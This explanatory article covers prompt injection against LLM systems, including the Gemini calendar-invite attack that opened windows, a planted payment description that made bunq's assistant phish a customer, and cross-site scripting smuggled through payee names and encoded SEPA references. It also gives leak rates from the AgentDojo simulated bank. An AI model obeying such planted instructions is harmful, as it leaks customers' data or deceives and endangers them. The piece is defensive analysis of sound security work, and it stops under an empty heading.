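# Prompt injection in high-stakes AI systems: banking assistants, medical AI, cars and robots

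## What is prompt injection?

Prompt injection is text that gets a system built on a large language model to follow instructions its owner or user did not give. A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers have put such models inside customer-service chatbots, search engines and email programs, and are now connecting them to bank accounts, medical records and machines. Any of these systems may take in text from a stranger, and the model may treat a sentence in that text as an instruction. An attacker can do this with ordinary prose, without breaking into anything or writing any code.

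### One stream of tokens

The model in an LLM application receives much more text than the user types. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an application that searches a user's inbox. The developer writes a template with slots for the user's hundred most recent emails and the search query, and an instruction to list and summarise the three emails that best answer the query. Whenever the user runs a search, ordinary code fills both slots and sends the result to the model as a single piece of text. The developer, the user and everyone who recently emailed the user have each written part of that text. If a spammer writes in an email that the assistant should always list that email first, the model receives this instruction alongside the developer's.

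The model converts the whole text into tokens, computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end and repeats. Every token goes through the same calculation, whoever wrote it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C writes that there is no "data" or "instructions" inside the model, "only ever 'next token'". Developers also train these models to pick out requests in text and act on them, because this makes them useful, but a request in an email looks much like a request from the user.

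A translation service is a minimal example. The developer writes one fixed line telling the model to translate the text below it. The service's code adds whatever the user typed and sends both to the model. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) tried this on OpenAI's model of the time with a sentence about a dog that protects the living room from chickens, and the model returned it in Spanish.

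Now suppose the user types a sentence telling the model to disregard the line above and print a short taunt. The code pastes it in as before, so the model receives two consecutive instructions. Translating the second would be a reasonable way to continue the text, and so would printing the taunt. When Riley Goodside tried this on GPT-3 in September 2022, the model printed the taunt. Goodside then added a warning to the developer's line, saying that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model and that it must keep translating regardless. The warning was only another sentence in the same input, and the model printed the taunt again.

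Model developers have since added special markers to the stream to separate the developer's instructions, the user's message, the model's own earlier output and any material fetched from outside. Training then teaches the model to give these parts different authority, so that it puts the developer's instructions above the user's and treats fetched material as information, not as instructions. But the markers are tokens too, and the model learns from examples how to respond to them. No separate mechanism enforces them.

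Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the markers affect a model's internal state. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each kind of marker and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which marker surrounded a given token. Only the markers differed, so the classifier had nothing else to learn from. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as fetched material. If the markers governed the model's internal state, the classifier should have stopped identifying these messages as user text. Across four models, it still gave an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent that the words came from a user, and never more than 20 per cent that they were fetched material.

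Attacks also succeed more often when this internal mislabelling is stronger. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get a model to send away a private file, keeping the command the same and varying the text around it. The command succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the model's internal state represented it as least like a user's message, and 70 per cent when it was represented as most like one. The four models are mid-sized, at 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones might separate the parts of the stream better.

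### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The translation example is a direct injection, in which the attacker is the person typing. Direct injection usually embarrasses or harms whoever runs the service. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text into material the system reads while serving someone else, such as a payment reference, a document or a sign. The attacker never accesses the application, and the user may never see the text. David C describes a recruiter who asks an LLM to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate.

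A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules, such as a rule against explaining how to build a bomb. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling this prompt injection. He proposes using that term only if an application has joined a developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text. Maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes this test.

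The difference between jailbreaking and prompt injection affects which defenses work. A jailbroken chatbot produces something its maker forbade, while a system under prompt injection may do something permissible, such as forwarding an email or making a payment, for the wrong person. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps little when the request would be harmless coming from the right source. Attackers can also combine the two techniques by hiding a jailbreak in a web page.

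Researchers use the term "prompt injection" in different ways. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) groups injection and jailbreaking together as "prompt hacking". *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt attack" instead, because some authors use "prompt injection" only for the indirect form. Anyone comparing success rates across studies therefore has to check what each study counted.

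### From a private report to a public game

Preamble privately reported the prompt injection weakness in GPT-3 to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and made the report public on 22 September, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) credits Jon Cefalu with the May report and Goodside with bringing the problem to the public in September. On 13 May 2022, a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to "a prompt-injection attack", and Willison (2025) credits that post with coining the term. Willison independently proposed the same name in a post the day after Goodside's examples, and that post popularised it.

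On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Pranksters embarrassed the startup by getting the bot to recite its instructions and, in one case, to announce that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first systematic account of the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that earlier work had assumed the attacker was the person typing. They mapped the ways planted text could reach a model, such as through a web page, an email, or a passage that the user unwittingly copies and pastes. They also listed what an attacker might achieve with it, including data theft, fraud, false summaries and denial of service.

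To test this, the team built a mock assistant that could search, read and send email, read an address book and keep notes. In one demonstration, the assistant forwarded the planted text to the user's contacts, so the injection spread like a computer worm. In another, it saved part of the planted text in its notes, and the text influenced it again in a later session. The team also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by placing instructions in a part of a web page that readers do not see. Bing Chat then tried to get the user's name and urged the user to follow a link. At the time, it ended the conversation if a user typed in a jailbreak, but it did not block similar text from a web page. These demonstrations used prepared content and showed that the attacks were possible, but did not measure how often they would work. Attacks on a code-completion tool were much less effective inside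 larger programs.

Meanwhile, the public mostly encountered prompt injection as a game. In May 2023, the security company Lakera released Gandalf, in which players try to get an LLM to reveal a made-up secret password. Pfister and colleagues report more than a million players and 40 million prompts and guesses.

Tensor Trust, the game behind Toyer and colleagues' paper, simulated a bank. Each player protected an account with an access code and wrote text to go before and after it. Together, these had to make an LLM print "access granted" for the right code and for nothing else. An attacker entered other text in place of the code, and if the model still granted access, the attacker took a share of the account's in-game money. Requiring a working code stopped defenders from winning by making the model refuse everybody, which would make a real application useless. Toyer and colleagues collected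 over 126,000 attacks and 46,000 defences, and saw techniques spread as players copied attacks that had worked against their own accounts.

HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, offered $37,500 in prizes. More than 2,800 people submitted over 600,000 prompts, trying to make models print a harmless phrase or reveal a hidden key. The organisers had written the ten challenges following the best practice of the time and thought they were robust. Contestants solved nine within the first few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

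An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a system does what the attacker wanted. Schulhoff and colleagues found that 7.7 per cent of the prompts people tried in the practice area worked, compared with 83 per cent of those they chose to submit. A low rate per attempt protects a system only if the attacker gives up. If every try had an independent 7.7 per cent chance of working, thirty tries would produce at least one success about nine times in ten, and real attackers also learn from their failures.

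The best-known prank took place in December 2023 on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, which had a chatbot running on ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that a user, Chris Bakke, told the bot to end every answer by declaring it a legally binding offer, however ridiculous the question, and then got it to accept one dollar for a 2024 Tahoe, which had a list price of $58,195. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) noted that the offer was not legally binding. The software's supplier shut the bot down on that site. The supplier's logs showed people trying to trick the bot for hours, with many refusals, and its chief executive said the bot never disclosed confidential data. This was direct injection against a system that could only produce text, and it caused the dealer some embarrassment.

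### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. A carelessly written website might build a command by inserting a visitor's username directly into it. A visitor who types the right punctuation can then end the name early and add their own command, perhaps one that deletes a table. As in the translation service, the program has joined trusted and untrusted text into one string.

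Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the username separately. The database engine treats the username as a value to look up, so no choice of characters can turn it into a command. This works because databases already handle commands and values differently. In 2022, Willison hoped for an LLM equivalent, with one input for instructions and another for data. A version of GPT-3 with two such inputs already existed, but text in the data input could still hijack it. By April 2023, he had concluded that the idea was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

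David C argues that the comparison with SQL injection has become dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a similar fix. He proposes another idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. For example, a company's printing service may be able to open every file. If an employee asks it to print a salary list they have no right to see, the service checks only its own permissions and prints the list. The fix is to check the permissions of the person asking.

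The repair is hard to apply to an LLM because it depends on knowing who is asking. The model has privileges, such as reading the inbox or calling the payment system, but it receives requests as tokens in a stream, and nothing in the stream reliably identifies who made them. David C therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit the damage a confused model can do. Whether better training could ever remove the weakness is still in dispute.

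### Tools, agents and images

A tool is a function the model can call, such as reading transactions, sending a payment or moving an arm. The model only produces text, so the developer describes the available tools in the prompt and the model writes out a call in an agreed format. Ordinary code then recognises the call, runs it and adds the result to the stream. An agent is an LLM-based system that takes actions through tools, often several in a row, to complete a task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) includes memory and planning in the definition, in contrast to a bare LLM, which takes one input and returns one output. Any tool result added to the stream may contain text that a stranger wrote.

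A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Software typically cuts the image into patches and converts each into numbers that the model processes together with the text tokens. Words on a photographed sign or a scanned letter can therefore affect the model much as typed words do. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues built an example of a prompt hidden in an image.

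HackAPrompt's organisers asked contest entrants to make a model print an exact phrase, partly because a tool call is also an exact string. Someone who can make a model print an arbitrary sentence word for word may also be able to make it print the command that sends a payment.

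## Why is it worse when a system holds private data or can act?

Prompt injection gives an attacker some control over what a model writes. The damage depends on what the surrounding software does with that text. The software may show it to a customer, or use it to look up an account, send money or run a motor.

### One instruction in four systems

Suppose a stranger hides an instruction in a document that someone else's AI system will read. The instruction is to use whatever access the system has for the stranger's benefit.

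If a chatbot holds no private data and cannot act, an injected instruction can only change what it writes. The attacker gets a rude or false answer that embarrasses the company, as happened to the Chevrolet dealer. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD turned off its customer-service bot after customers got it to reply with foul language. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* quotes The Economist calling this "annoying rather than costly".

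An assistant that can read bank balances exposes the customer's private information instead. The attacker needs a way to get that information out, because an answer that only the customer sees is useless to the attacker. If the information gets out, nobody can take it back. The bank can issue new account numbers, but the attacker still knows what the customer earns and whom they pay.

If an agent can make payments, an attacker can use it to steal money directly. This harm can be easier to repair than a data leak, because a bank may stop the transfer in time or refund the customer, although somebody still bears the loss if the money can't be recovered.

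Prompt injection against a system that controls physical devices may earn the attacker no money, but it can open a window or stop a car. It can endanger passers-by who never chose to use the system, as well as its users. The command is often easy to reverse, but reversing it does not undo a burglary or an injury that has already happened.

David C of the NCSC gives a general rule that, for a system with tools, the impact of prompt injection is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. A designer can apply this rule without knowing anything about the model. If the balance tool can return every account the customer holds, the designer should assume that the attacker can read them all, even if customers only ever ask about one. If the payment tool accepts any payee and any amount, the attacker could empty the account. The rule helps a designer estimate the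 most damage an attacker could do through the tools, but not how likely an attack is to succeed.

### The invitation that opened the windows

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Google's AI assistant, Gemini, which had several of these powers at once. Gemini could read a user's email and calendar, open apps on an Android phone and control devices in the home. The researchers ran the attacks on their own accounts.

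In Gemini, a central model called the orchestrator talks to the user and calls specialised agents for the calendar, email, home devices and phone functions. Google had prevented these agents from calling one another. Each agent also kept its working text private and passed only its output to the orchestrator, but the attack travelled in that output.

The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with an injection in its title. Nothing happens until the victim asks Gemini about the week's events. The orchestrator then calls the calendar agent, which returns the event titles, including the attacker's. The orchestrator's input now contains an instruction to open the windows when the victim says "thanks" or something similar. Gemini lists the events, the victim thanks it, and it calls the home agent to open the windows.

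The delay helped the attack get around Google's safety measures, according to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025). By the time Gemini calls the home agent, it has finished the calendar request, and the latest input is the user's own polite reply. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had demonstrated the same trick against Gemini in February 2024. When the team showed its version in a Tel Aviv flat, the lights went out, the boiler came on and the smart shutters over four windows rolled up.

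The paper covers 14 attack scenarios. For disinformation it relies on an earlier demonstration by Rehberger, and it presents phishing and a self-spreading worm as extensions of attacks that the team did run. To rate the scenarios, Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for the car industry. Each threat's impact score is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy scores. Its likelihood score is the average of six marks from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, prior knowledge, preparation time and what the user has to do. A grid combines the two scores into a risk rating.

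| Risk rating | Threats | Estimated rating with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Opening windows; streaming the user's video through Zoom; stealing emails; an email worm | Medium |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details; phishing | Medium |
| High | Abusive messages; starting the boiler; switching lights; locating the user | Low |
| Medium | Spam; deleting or adding calendar events; downloading a file | Very low |
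| Low | Disinformation saved in the assistant's memory | Very low |

The paper's headline figure is 73 per cent of threats rated high or critical, but its own list gives ten of 14, or 71 per cent. The team delivered the Zoom attack by both invitation and email, and counting it twice would give 11 of 15, which may explain the difference.

The ratings depend heavily on how easy the attacks are to mount. An attacker needs a laptop, ordinary computing skills, the victim's email address and less than a day. None of the six marks measures how often Gemini followed the injected text, so "very likely" does not mean a high attack success rate. The same action can also get different impact scores for different kinds of harm. Opening a window counts as a minor operational harm because the user can close it, a severe safety harm because a burglar could climb in, and a critical privacy harm because someone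 could photograph the occupant.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google then required explicit approval for more of Gemini's risky operations, including controlling devices and acting across applications. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) gives deleting a calendar event as an example of an action that may need confirmation. The company also improved its removal of suspicious links and added classifiers trained to spot injected instructions. It reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held.

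Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, told Wired that no malicious hackers had exploited the flaws and that real-world prompt injections were "exceedingly rare". Wen also said the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add events to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of the attacks had worked through email subjects and document titles. The default setting does make the calendar attack harder for a stranger, but it offers less protection against a colleague or former partner whom the calendar already recognises.

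The last column of the table is an untested forecast. Nassi and colleagues assumed that an attacker facing a full set of defences would need AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors and several months. In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported a much simpler attack on the defences Google had deployed. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes how Miggo put an instruction worded like a plausible user request in an invitation's description. When the victim asked about their schedule, Gemini summarised their private meetings in a new calendar event that the attacker could read. Miggo said this got past the protections Google had added after the earlier study, Android Authority reports. Google fixed this vulnerability too. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes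 for Google that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Miggo's attack needed three things from Gemini: access to private meetings, exposure to a stranger's text, and a way to put the results where the stranger could see them. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any system combining private data, untrusted content and external communication lets an attacker steal the data. Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft, because the attacker then has no data to take, no way to reach the model, or no way to get the data out.

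Willison thinks a system's means of sending data out is usually the easiest part to remove, but designers can overlook one. Loading a picture from the web can leak data, for example, because the model can write a customer's balance into the picture's address, which the attacker's server records when the browser requests it. Anthropic tried to prevent such leaks by letting its assistant Claude open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages Claude had already opened. Ayush Paul exploited the permission to follow links by building a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, leading to further pages of letters. The site contained injected instructions for Claude to spell out the user's details by following the links, and Willison reports that Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed that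 permission.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stealing data to taking actions. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change something or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or another reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. The designer could limit the assistant to mail from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or have the user approve messages to new recipients.

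The lethal trifecta does not apply to a delivery robot that follows written signs, holds no private data and sends nothing out, yet a false sign might send the robot into somebody's path. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts, acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft and welcomes Meta's addition of "change state". Meta's original diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", and Willison objected that an agent with only those two could still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can act freely only where nothing important is at stake, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

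On Ayzenberg's reading, the robot has all three properties, because its motors are a sensitive system. The Rule of Two therefore covers physical harm, but it leaves the robot's designer few options, because the motors account for both B and C, and a robot in a public street cannot avoid seeing signs that strangers have put up. The remaining option is supervision, and having a person approve each action is practical for opening a window but hardly for steering through traffic.

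Approval can also fail when there is plenty of time. Anthropic slipped one clearly dangerous command into the approval requests shown to 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent. Only 13.6 per cent refused it, according to figures Willison quotes. Meta itself warns that users may confirm a warning without reading it.

Neither rule covers bad advice. A medical assistant that reads a patient's records and incoming letters, and only displays answers, has A and B but not C, so it satisfies the Rule of Two. An injection in one of the letters might still change the dose it recommends, and a doctor or patient might act on the answer. Meta lists misinformation among the "lower consequence" outcomes that its rule does not address. Nassi and colleagues gave disinformation their lowest rating because they counted only its effect on the user's mental wellbeing. Both judgements fit spam better than they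 fit medical advice. David C's rule has the same gap unless the designer treats the person who acts on the answer as one of the system's tools.

### Repeated attempts and many victims

The thirty-try estimate for HackAPrompt comes from a general formula. If each attempt independently works with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

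1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding and the attacker tries 100 times, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The attacker therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. If a defence cuts the success rate per attempt to 0.1 per cent, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same overall chance, which is easy to do with a script.

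Real attempts are not independent. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, worked 4.7 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rate as 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38 and 99 per cent. One likely reason for the difference is that some test cases are much harder than others, so if fifty attacks on a case have failed, the next will probably fail too.

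The value of p also depends on where the developer deploys the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6 per cent without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

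An attacker can also try many people once instead of one person many times. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker sends 2 cents to each of a million customers, with an injection in the payment reference, much like the one-cent transfers in the next section. Ignoring fees, this costs 20,000 euros. If one in a thousand works, the attacker has 1,000 victims at 20 euros each, and makes a profit if the average victim loses more than that. A bank that had tested its assistant with 100 such payments would most likely have seen none succeed. Calendar invitations cost even less, since the attacker only has to add more addresses.

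Willison argues that a 1 per cent failure rate is unacceptable in security, because an attacker will look for the cases that fail. He was objecting to a suggestion in The Economist that AI developers should live with small failure rates, as engineers often do. Its example was the Victorian engineers who built in extra strength because they could not trust the quality of their iron. This kind of redundancy works against random faults, such as flaws in iron. Two safeguards that each miss one random fault in a hundred will together miss only one in 10,000, provided they fail independently. But an attacker can keep rewording an injection until it passes both, and then send the successful version to everybody.

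Newer models are much harder to attack. In July 2026 a testing company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against Anthropic's coding agent running Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and none succeeded. Willison found this encouraging but wanted more independent confirmation. In June, after a separate run of 6,000 attempts had failed, Willison (2026) wrote that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed, and advised against deploying any system in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

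## How can an attacker turn a banking assistant against the customer?

Anyone who knows a customer's account number can send them a small payment with a message attached. Until recently only the customer read that message, but banks are now adding LLM-based assistants to their apps that read it too. In 2026, two security companies used tiny payments to turn banks' assistants against the account holder.

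### From the question to the answer

Suppose a customer asks the assistant in the bank's app for an overview of recent transactions. The app sends the question to the assistant's software along with a session token, a code from the login that identifies the customer to the bank's servers. The software fetches the transactions and puts them into the model's prompt, together with the developer's instructions and the question. The model writes an answer, and the app displays it. If the assistant can also take actions, the model may write a tool call instead, for example to add a payee.

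A stranger can write some of what the model reads:

| What the model reads | Who determines it | Can a stranger put a sentence there? |
|---|---|---|
| Balance, date, currency | The bank's systems | No |
| Amount of an incoming payment | The payer | No, only a number |
| Payment reference or description | The payer | Yes |
| Merchant's name and details | Mostly the merchant | Sometimes, if short |
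| Uploaded invoice or letter | Whoever made the document | Yes, including text the customer cannot see |
| Emails and support messages | Whoever wrote them | Yes |
| Names of saved payees | The customer, perhaps copying from an invoice | Indirectly |
| The bank's product information | The bank | Not normally |

The payment reference is especially useful to an attacker because it arrives without the customer doing anything, whereas an invoice reaches the model only if the customer uploads it.

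### Asking for someone else's balance

A dishonest customer can also try direct injection. Suppose a customer asks for a neighbour's balance and claims to be the bank's auditor. In a well-built assistant, the request fails even if the model complies. The model writes a call to the balance tool with the neighbour's account number. The code that runs the tool takes the customer's identity from the session token, which the model cannot change, and the bank's server refuses the call because that customer is not authorised to read the account. The model might invent a balance, but it cannot reveal the real one, because that never entered its prompt.

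A banking assistant is vulnerable when its developer lets the model decide whose records a customer may see. One quick way to build an assistant is to give it a login that can read every customer's records, and to tell the model in its prompt to discuss only the records of the person it is talking to. That rule is just more text in the model's input, like the warning that Goodside added to GPT-3's instructions without effect. An attacker can open an account and keep rewording a request for other people's records until the model complies, and can then get any customer's records this way. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) points to a similar failure outside banking, in which Meta's support bot would send a password-reset link for one person's account to somebody else's email address.

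The authorisation check protects customers from each other, but it does little against indirect injection, because the request comes from the victim's own session. The token is valid and the victim is entitled to see the balance and make payments, so the server lets the request through. The check still limits the damage from each injection to one customer's data and money, and both of the 2026 attacks stayed within that limit.

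### A two-cent transfer and a false security request

Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, tested the assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026, *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*). The attacker transferred 2 cents to a customer's account, with an injection in the description. The customer then asked the assistant a routine question, such as a request to see recent transactions. The software retrieved the transactions, including the attacker's, and passed them to the model. The model followed the injected text and asked the customer to confirm their identity again, as though the bank required it.

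This is phishing, in which a criminal imitates a trusted organisation to get someone's login details. A customer who distrusts emails and text messages might open the bank's app to check whether a request is real, but here the false request appeared inside the app. Because the assistant could read the customer's account, the message could mention real transactions. The assistant did not need to be able to move money, since the attacker was relying on the customer to act.

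bunq already had filters to catch injected instructions. They caught a crude injection with high confidence, but missed one that avoided the stock phrases and resembled ordinary transaction text. Vissers and Van hamme argue that a filter examining a description by itself cannot see what the model will do once that description sits beside a customer's question.

They discussed several remedies with bunq. The bank could keep unnecessary transaction fields out of the prompt, separate data from instructions more clearly, restrict links in the assistant's answers and watch for unusual output. The assistant can answer many questions without payment descriptions, such as how much a customer has spent in total. But the bank cannot always leave them out, because the assistant needs them to tell a customer what a payment was for. Blue41 says it checked the measures bunq adopted and that they resolved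 the vulnerability, but does not say which ones they were.

This was a controlled demonstration. Blue41's account, published on 29 April 2026, includes no success rate and no evidence of how many customers would have believed the message. In another, undated version, Blue41 calls bunq only "a leading European bank" and gives no dates for the discovery or the repair. That version also lists the transfer as 1 cent in a caption and 2 cents in the text.

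Blue41 argues that filters are not enough and that banks should monitor how their assistants behave. It sells this monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its test supports the point about filters but provides no evidence that monitoring would have caught this attack.

### A payment reference that became code

Positive Security tested the assistant at an unnamed bank where it has a business account. The assistant could look up customer data and trigger actions, such as adding a payee. The attack combined prompt injection with cross-site scripting (XSS), a much older type of website vulnerability.

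A web page is text in which certain characters make the browser do things such as show a picture or run a program. A website that displays a stranger's text should first convert those characters into a form that the browser only displays. If it doesn't, any program in the stranger's text runs in the visitor's browser as though the site's owner had written it. On a bank's website, that program can use the customer's open session.

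The tester asked the assistant to add a payee whose name contained the markup for an image. The assistant repeated the name in its reply, and the browser rendered the markup as an image. The bank was evidently displaying the model's output without first converting markup to plain text. Something blocked the best-known way of attaching a script to an image, but a less common one from a public list worked, and the whole search took two minutes.

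The team then wrote a version that loaded a longer program from the team's own server. A content security policy tells the browser where it may load code from, but the bank had none that blocked this.

So far, the attack threatened only customers who could be persuaded to paste it into their own chat. The team therefore tried two ways for a stranger to deliver it.

The team made a PDF invoice with white text on a white background, which the model could read but the customer could not see. The customer uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee. The hidden text included the code as part of the payee's name and gave a plausible reason for repeating the name in full. A blunt order to repeat it was more likely to trigger the bank's filters. The assistant repeated the name, and the code ran.

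**A payment reference** was harder to use, because references in SEPA, the common system for euro transfers, can contain at most 140 characters from a restricted set. The set leaves out the angle brackets that web markup needs, so this kind of attack would be very unlikely to work on an ordinary banking website. The team got around the limits by describing the forbidden characters in permitted ones and splitting the text across two one-cent transfers. The text included an instruction to join and decode the parts, which the model did after the payment system had accepted both references as harmless.

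Once running, the code fetched the customer's email address from the bank and sent it to the team's server. The team did not try to move money, but it says that multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, was the only remaining limit on what the code could do in the session, including emptying the account.

The evidence for the payment-reference attack is weaker than Positive Security's summary suggests. According to the summary, a customer could trigger the attack just by asking for the month's transactions, but in the recorded demonstration, the person playing the customer also repeated some of the attacker's instructions in the question. The team says it was using a live bank and wanted to limit the number of suspicious payments it sent. The invoice attack needed only an ordinary request from the customer.

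The team did not test two other possibilities. The assistant had forwarded one conversation to a human support agent, and if the support software also rendered the markup, the code might have run on the bank's side. The bank also advertises AI agents that continuously analyse transactions. These might have flagged the strange references or been another target.

Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July 2026 and sent a reminder two days later. The bank acknowledged the report nine minutes after the reminder, and within another two and a half hours said the flaw should now be fixed. A quick retest that afternoon suggested the website now always converted the markup. At one stage the bank had classified the flaw as one that customers could use only against themselves, and Positive Security had to explain why that was wrong. Positive Security published its account on 10 August.

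The fix is ordinary code that applies to everything the model writes, so it works however an attacker words the injection. But it only stops the browser from running the output as code. A model that follows instructions in a payment reference could still write a false security request in plain text, as bunq's assistant did.

Neither case shows how common these weaknesses are. Positive Security easily found the flaw it reported, but notes that only holders of a particular business account could have looked for it. Security companies are also more likely to publish a successful attack than a failed one.

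### Leaks from a simulated bank

Measuring how often such attacks work takes many trials, so researchers use simulations instead of real customers. AgentDojo, a simulated test environment released in 2024, contains 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, set in an office, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. The banking part has 11 tools, nine attacker goals and 16 tasks that a customer might request, such as summarising a statement. In each test, the researcher plants an instruction in data that the agent will read, then has the agent carry out the customer's task.

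AgentDojo measures how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly during one, and how often the attacker succeeds. As in Tensor Trust, a defence cannot score well just by refusing everything.

Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, used the simulated bank to study theft of personal data. AgentDojo's existing leak tests involved information that arrived through a source the attacker controlled, such as a security code in an email. They tested whether planted text could extract anything the agent had seen while doing the customer's task. They wrote four versions of an instruction to email the customer's data to the attacker. The versions asked for the balance and address, the password alone, the password and balance, or all three. They tried each version with all 16 tasks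 on six models, for 64 combinations per model.

The attack succeeded about 20 per cent of the time on most models and 40 per cent on Llama 4. The success rate depended heavily on which data the attacker requested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disclosed data in 93 per cent of tests when the instruction didn't ask for the password. When the instruction asked only for the password, every model except Llama 4 refused every time. This is probably because developers had trained the models to treat passwords as sensitive, while a request for a balance and address looked harmless.

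Asking for other data alongside the password weakened this protection. With one additional item, GPT-3.5 revealed the password in 18.75 per cent of tests and Llama 4 in 12.5 per cent. With two, most of the models revealed it at least occasionally. The attacks also lowered most models' success rate on the customers' own tasks by 15 to 50 percentage points.

These rates may overstate how much data would leave a real bank. In Alizadeh and colleagues' threat model, the agent emails the data to the attacker. But in the sample responses they print, the model states the customer's balance and city in an answer, which would not reach the attacker unless the agent also sent the email.

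The team also tested whether addressing the model and the customer by name helps the attacker. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 12.7 per cent with neither name, 15.8 per cent with the customer's correct name and 16.8 per cent with both names correct. Wrong guesses lowered the rate slightly. In banking, an attacker often already knows the customer's name, because people normally enter the recipient's name when they make a transfer.

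How well a defence works can depend on the tasks used to test it. On the original 16 tasks, two defences cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to zero. One was a separate classifier that stopped the agent when it detected an injection, and the other repeated the customer's request after every tool call. A third, which limited the agent to the tools its task required, cut the rate to 3.1 per cent. Alizadeh and colleagues then added 32 tasks, covering services such as loans, cards and security alerts. Across all 48, about 15 per cent of attacks succeeded without a defence, and no defence cut the rate to zero. Repeating the customer's request was much less effective than before. The classifier and the tool limit still brought the rate close to zero, but the classifier also stopped the agent from completing many legitimate tasks.

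Tasks involving account information, authentication and security alerts were among the most vulnerable. They normally require the agent to look up personal details and pass them on, which resembles the attack. The results are less clear for everyday questions about transactions, like the one used in both real cases. Alizadeh and colleagues place transaction tasks among the less vulnerable in their results, but in their conclusion they give transactional queries as an example of the more vulnerable kind.

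All six models are now old, and newer ones are much harder to attack, so these percentages do not describe a current banking assistant. But the attacks were also simple. Even the strongest version used only the best of four fixed wordings for each task, whereas a determined attacker would study the defence and keep revising the text. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks rather than under real financial conditions. They add that banks' private data and systems make such work hard to reproduce.

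### Agents that customers bring themselves

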